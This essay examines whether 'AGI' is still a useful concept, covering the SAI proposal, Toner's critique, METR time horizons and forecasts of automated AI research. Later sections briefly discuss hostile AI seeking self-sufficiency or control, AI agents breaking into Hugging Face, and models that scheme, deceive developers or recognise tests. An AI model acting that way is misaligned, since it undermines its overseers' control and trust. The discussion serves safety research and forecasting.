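His evidence is more useful against the biological analogy in Goldfeder and colleagues' case. They argue that natural selection tends to favour specialists, but the animals that survived mass extinctions were often the ones with broad diets and flexible habits. Sabre-toothed cats were well equipped to kill large prey and died out as that prey disappeared. Specialists lose their advantage to generalists when conditions change, so a laboratory can't use an analogy with evolution to decide which to build unless it knows how quickly the demand for each task will change.

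### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that people can't do. A system wouldn't need to have all these skills at once, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new ones.

SAI is very broad for a proposal that favours specialisation. It covers everything in the usual human-level definitions of AGI, adds tasks beyond human ability and requires the system to become better than people at all of them. It differs from those definitions mainly in measuring learning instead of existing skill, as Chollet's definition also does, and in avoiding the word "general".

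The definition depends on the word "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They need it to exclude endless pointless tasks, and suggest that economic value or social agreement might decide what counts. They say the exact choice makes little difference to their argument, but it can change which system measures as more adaptable. Suppose one system learns nine tasks in an hour each and a tenth in 1,000 hours, while another needs 50 hours for each of the ten. The first averages 100.9 hours and the second 50, so the second looks more adaptable. If the tenth task turns out to be useless, the first system is 50 times as fast. Evaluators would also have to agree on how well a system must perform a task to count as having learned it, and whether to measure hours, examples or computing costs.

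SAI doesn't require any particular design, but the paper favours three ideas. The first is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from other parts. Today's language models were produced this way. The second is world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a system can plan before it acts. The third is to make these predictions about a compact summary of a scene instead of every pixel. A robot crossing a garden, for example, needs to predict where the path goes but not how each leaf will move. LeCun has promoted this approach for years. The paper also recommends a variety of designs and systems made of several parts, because it argues that the field's concentration on language models slows progress.

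One of Goldfeder and colleagues' arguments against language models now looks weak. They argue that errors build up because these models produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance of getting n tokens right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this falls to 37% after 1,000 tokens and to less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. But this argument assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Mythos produced a billion tokens while it worked on the AES attack, and it proposed and rejected several ideas before it found one that worked. If it had made even one irreversible error per ten million tokens on average, it would have had practically no chance of success.

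The successes of 2026 are good evidence that building general systems works. A laboratory that wants help with physics, cryptography and software has a strong reason to train one broad model, and to add dedicated systems where speed and precision matter. That does not make AGI the right description of the laboratory's aim, because its researchers could describe the same work as SAI, or as a list of jobs they want a machine to do. Someone could also think that AGI is a good description of the aim and that a team of specialised systems is the best way to achieve it.

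The choice of description matters if it changes which projects people value. AlphaFold adds nothing to a score that covers only the abilities of an educated adult. It is the paper's main example of why specialisation wins, but it wouldn't score well as an SAI either, because it learned one task and can't adapt to others. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a true SAI would produce something like AlphaFold for each important problem. A system that could do that for any problem people brought to it would need to be very general.

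## Using the concept to forecast AI and plan for its risks

A government that expects machines to take over most office work within five years should probably start changing its tax system now, while one that expects this in fifty years can wait. People usually discuss such questions by forecasting when AGI will arrive, even if they distrust the term. Milan, in an exchange posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that everyone now says AGI isn't well specified and then talks about when it will come. These people may just be inconsistent, but they may also need the concept.

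### Four arguments for keeping the concept

The simplest defence of the concept is that it lets people describe where AI is heading. Someone who said in 2005 that AGI would transform the economy meant systems far more capable than a spam filter, and listeners understood this without a definition. People can likewise prepare for AGI without knowing exactly where it begins.

AGI can also mark the threshold beyond which AI could keep a civilisation going and continue to improve without people. Crossing it would change AI's relationship with people, much as a colony's relationship with its home country changes once it can grow its own food and no longer depends on supply ships. On this view, superintelligence is a later threshold, beyond which people could no longer make any correction that the AI resisted. Both thresholds would matter even if nobody could say exactly when AI crossed them.

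A third argument is that, if general intelligence brings many abilities with it, someone who learns that a system is generally intelligent can predict what it will do without testing each ability separately.

Lastly, people who discuss advanced AI every day need shorthand, because they can't restate a full definition in every comment. That is a good reason to have some word for it, but the word saves time only if listeners understand it the same way. *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* observes that people use "AGI" both for AI that has agency and can actively learn new facts and for AI that lacks these abilities. It proposes "sapience" for AI with understanding and self-awareness. But people would have to explain "sapience" too, until enough others adopted it.

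### The short inference

The third argument promises the most, because it would let people learn something new from the fact that a system is an AGI. It runs as follows:

1. Any generally intelligent system can automate AI research.
2. This system is generally intelligent.
3. Therefore this system can automate AI research.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The difficulty is in establishing the second premise without already knowing the conclusion.

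If "generally intelligent" means able to do every cognitive task that people can do, the first premise is true by definition, because AI research is one of those tasks. But an evaluator would then have to check that a system could do AI research before calling it generally intelligent. If 90% of the tasks are enough, the evaluator could skip AI research, but it might be in the 10% that the system can't do, so the first premise could be false.

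The inference is more useful if general intelligence is a distinct thing with recognisable signs. A doctor who identifies a virus from its genes can predict symptoms that the patient doesn't have yet. Similarly, an evaluator who found whatever makes a mind general in a system could predict that the system would be able to do research before it had done any. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a strong version of this view, in which a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between," and only an AGI has truly transformative abilities. If that were right, forecasters could learn most of what they want to know about a system by establishing whether it is an AGI. But the available evidence is at least as consistent with generality being a matter of degree.

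Some defenders of the concept hold the weaker view that general intelligence is real, that today's language models only approximate it, and that an approximation could still be powerful enough to be dangerous. They compare this to approximating sin x by x, which is very accurate when x is small and measured in radians. At x = 0.1 the error is less than 0.0002, but at x = 3 the approximation gives 3 and the true value is about 0.14. A model could similarly match a general mind on work that resembles its training and fail badly elsewhere. On this view, learning that a system is an AGI would be very informative, but learning that it isn't would remove only one reason to expect it to transform the world.

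Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so broad ability is some evidence of research ability. This statistical inference doesn't require general intelligence to be a distinct ability. The evidence is currently weakest for the parts of research that depend on judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved rapidly at coding, but a forecaster who inferred from this that they could choose a research direction would have been wrong.

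### Toner's argument that the concept has expired

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI used to be a useful concept but no longer is. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which differ on whether AI must match or exceed people, at most or all tasks, and in skill or in learning. When AI could only read postcodes and filter spam, it was so far from meeting any of these definitions that their differences didn't matter. Today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others.

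Toner complains that speakers can no longer rely on listeners to understand "AGI" the way they mean it. One person may mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine that works just like a human brain. She doesn't object to vagueness itself, since justice and freedom are vague too. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not.

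AI's capabilities are jagged. It became excellent at some tasks years before it was any good at others, so it doesn't meet all the definitions of AGI at the same time. It might have done so, more or less, if it had developed as a child does, gaining knowledge, memory, judgement and practical sense roughly together. Andrew Conner, in the exchange with Milan, imagines a nineteenth-century inventor who dreams of an "artificial general machine". Machines now move earth far better than people and wash dishes about as well, but people still do most of the work of making clothes. We can say when machines overtook people at digging, but not when they overtook people at mechanical work as a whole.

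Suppose a finance minister asks in December 2026 when AGI will arrive. The answer depends on the definition:

- If AGI means AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, it has already arrived, according to the Nature article by Chen and colleagues that Daily Nous discussed.
- If AGI means AI that could automate all white-collar work, it may arrive around the end of 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that such AI will exist before 2028.
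- If AGI means AI that could survive and grow without people, it may take until the 2030s. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a similar definition in 2025. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

These answers are up to ten years apart, but one person could consistently accept all of them because they concern different events. For the same reason, the minister should not average them. AI that already exists affects how schools set homework, automation of all office work would affect income tax, and AI that no longer needed people would raise the question of whether people could still control it.

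### Irving's drive to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers this kind of scepticism by comparing progress towards AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. As people get closer, they may argue more about whether they have arrived, but that doesn't mean the Bay Area isn't real.

On a drive to San Francisco, nobody crossing Nebraska would think they had reached the Bay Area. Two hours from the city, one passenger might say they had, while another might say that only the city and its suburbs count. Their disagreement would be a sign that they were close. The disputes in 2026 over whether AGI had arrived could likewise be a sign that it was close, since nobody needed to dispute whether a postcode reader was an AGI.

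Irving's point is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the disputes that general intelligence is a fiction. It is a weaker answer to Toner, who accepts that general intelligence is real. She could reply that "meet me in the Bay Area" is enough for a driver still in Nebraska, but that a driver at the Golden Gate Bridge needs an address.

The parts of the Bay Area are also close together, so a driver who reaches one can soon reach the others, whereas the events that people call AGI could be years apart. How much this matters depends on how fast AI progresses and how far ahead someone is planning. If all the events happen within three years, a person planning a forty-year career can treat AGI as a single event, but a laboratory deciding what to test next month can't.

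### What METR's time horizons measure

Toner thinks people mainly use the concept of AGI to predict either that the world will change abruptly or that AI still has a long way to go. She recommends that people who predict an abrupt change name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. Several candidate milestones already exist, and many forecasters use the same scale to estimate when AI will reach them.

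The scale is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models have reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours refer to how long a skilled person would need, and a model may finish the same task in minutes. Such a model couldn't necessarily replace an employee for three days, because an employee's three days usually include work that nobody can score automatically.

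The individual figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do almost everything in the test, so the results gave little information about its limits.

The trend is steadier than the horizons themselves. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models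 reach any given horizon by only about four months. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

A bigger problem for forecasters is that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to a milestone such as fully automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would, and they note that people strongly disagree about whether growth will speed up. Forecasters can easily calculate the effect of both uncertainties, starting from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026.

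| Horizon needed | If every doubling takes 3.6 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | October 2028 |

In the right-hand column, the doubling times add up to 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. The choice of column may depend on one's view of general intelligence. A person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, so someone who thinks models are acquiring the same general ability would expect their later doublings to come faster, while someone who thinks models only approximate it would expect the trend to continue or slow down. The concept of general intelligence therefore helps people make predictions here, and METR's future results can test them.

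### Automated AI research

Many forecasters care most about when AI will be able to do AI research, because it could then speed up its own improvement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes an earlier step, the Automated Coder. AI reaches this step when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

A company can reach this milestone and still need its engineers. Suppose the engineers could build 100 features a month without AI, the AI could build 120 without the engineers, and together they could build 400. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, but dismissing the engineers would cut its output by 70%. Full automation would require that the engineers add almost nothing.

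Because time horizons are a poor guide to this milestone, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to track how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI currently made engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, AI would make them nine times as fast after two years. The speed-up is closer to what forecasters want to know than a test score is. But forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up would count as an Automated Coder, and much of the evidence is employees' own estimates.

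A clear definition of such a milestone doesn't help the public much if only the company can tell whether it has reached it. No company will dismiss its staff to find out, so outsiders need access to its records. METR attempted to measure the effect of AI inside one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

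### A forecast without the word AGI

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November 2026 uses two milestones in place of AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress surprised Lifland and colleagues, who had been working with a mathematical model of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put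 the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. Their forecast was specific enough for METR's estimate to make it look badly wrong, whereas a forecast of AGI is hard to test in this way.

They then tried several ways of predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
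| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of their model that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group thinks companies are not on track to make such a system safe, so it wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

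Several of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. An error in that information could shift them all in the same direction. The second milestone also has some of the old vagueness. Lifland and colleagues describe Top-Expert-Dominating AI both as better than experts at "virtually all tasks" and as able to automate all white-collar work. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because surgeons and electricians do many tasks that aren't white-collar work. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the better forecasting target because it concerns one kind of work and one choice.

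### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's preferred milestone, described in Planned Obsolescence, is a self-sufficient population of AI systems, meaning one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and put up buildings for them, and it would eventually have to invent replacements for materials that ran out.

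The definition covers what AI systems run as well as what they could do. A model might be able to operate a power station, but if people still operated all the power stations, the AI population might not survive without people. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

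Self-sufficiency is directly relevant to extinction risk because AI systems that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But this reasoning applies only to systems whose goals include survival. A model that helped someone release a deadly pathogen could cause a catastrophe without any plan for the aftermath. Cotra also warns that AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work, so people should take precautions before AI becomes self-sufficient.

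Her own odds are probably out of date. She gave them in January, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 had been much too conservative. But a population of machines would need much more than software engineering to maintain a chip industry, so faster progress in coding doesn't shorten the wait by the same amount.

### Transformative AI and "powerful AI"

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters who use this concept can focus on the consequences most people care about without settling what intelligence is or how a system works. However, they may be able to confirm the change only after it has happened, when it is too late to prepare. The consequences may also come at different times. For example, AI could double the pace of technological progress years before or after it left half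 of all workers unable to find a job. Toner points out that some experts expect enormous changes that would barely appear in economic statistics. She suggests more vivid signs, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can work alone on long tasks and do anything a person could do through a computer. He adds that its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Most definitions of AGI leave out speed and the number of copies, though a million brilliant chemists would have a very different effect from one. But "most relevant fields" is as open to interpretation as the phrases in other definitions, and people who know only the name "powerful AI" learn none of these details, since it could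 also describe a chess program.

### How "superintelligence" is losing its meaning

Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" to people who want to say that AI could still become far more capable. She accepts that it is also vague, but thinks it is still far enough from existing systems to give a useful sense of direction, as AGI was twenty years ago.

The US government has since made that harder. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's reasoning that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. But the order gives the new term the existing legal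 definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set, including a spam filter that predicts which messages are junk.

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" leaves legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Agencies mix the terms. Giella found that a State Department page introduces its Pax Silica programme as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a large language model that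 had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence."

The confusion could affect policy. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He obviously did not mean ordinary software such as spam filters, but a bill that used the word without defining it would leave courts to decide whether the ban covered a hypothetical machine or nearly every program that makes a prediction.

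Even without the order, AI's uneven capabilities would eventually have made the word "superintelligence" hard to apply. If it means AI that is far better than people in "most or all" respects, people will disagree about whether it covers a system that outclasses every mathematician but can't load a dishwasher, just as they now disagree about AGI.

### What safety research would gain or lose

Safety researchers who stop relying on the concept of AGI can write rules that depend on something measurable. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when AI capabilities improve, or seem about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.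 In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. People can still dispute whether a measurable threshold has been met, but better data could settle this dispute because it is about a rate of progress. A promise to act "once we have AGI" would have left the company free to argue about what the term means.

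Specific milestones also help researchers decide what to look for. Cotra asks how a hostile AI would become self-sufficient, which leads to more practical questions, such as whether a model is trying to obtain its own computing power or persuade people to run equipment for it. Researchers can study these behaviours in current models, whether or not anyone considers them generally intelligent. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows why it would be a mistake to wait for AGI before studying them.

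A list of milestones has a serious gap, however, because it covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. General models often turn out to have unplanned abilities, so a laboratory that tested only for automated research and self-sufficiency might overlook a model that had become unusually good at manipulating voters. Specialists who replaced "AGI" with milestones would also lose a word that outsiders recognise. "AGI may arrive in 2027" is vague, but a legislator will remember it, while specialists would have to explain what "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" means before a forecast about it was useful to outsiders.

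Safety researchers would also have to re-examine older arguments that treat general intelligence as a single thing. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that an AI can't be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. If that is right, brilliant engineering is a warning that a model may be able to deceive its developers. If the two abilities can develop separately, a brilliant engineer might be unable to scheme well, and even a mediocre engineer might be dangerous. Without knowing which view is correct, a laboratory can test for deception separately and place less trust in a reassuring result when the model's other abilities suggest it could have recognized the test.
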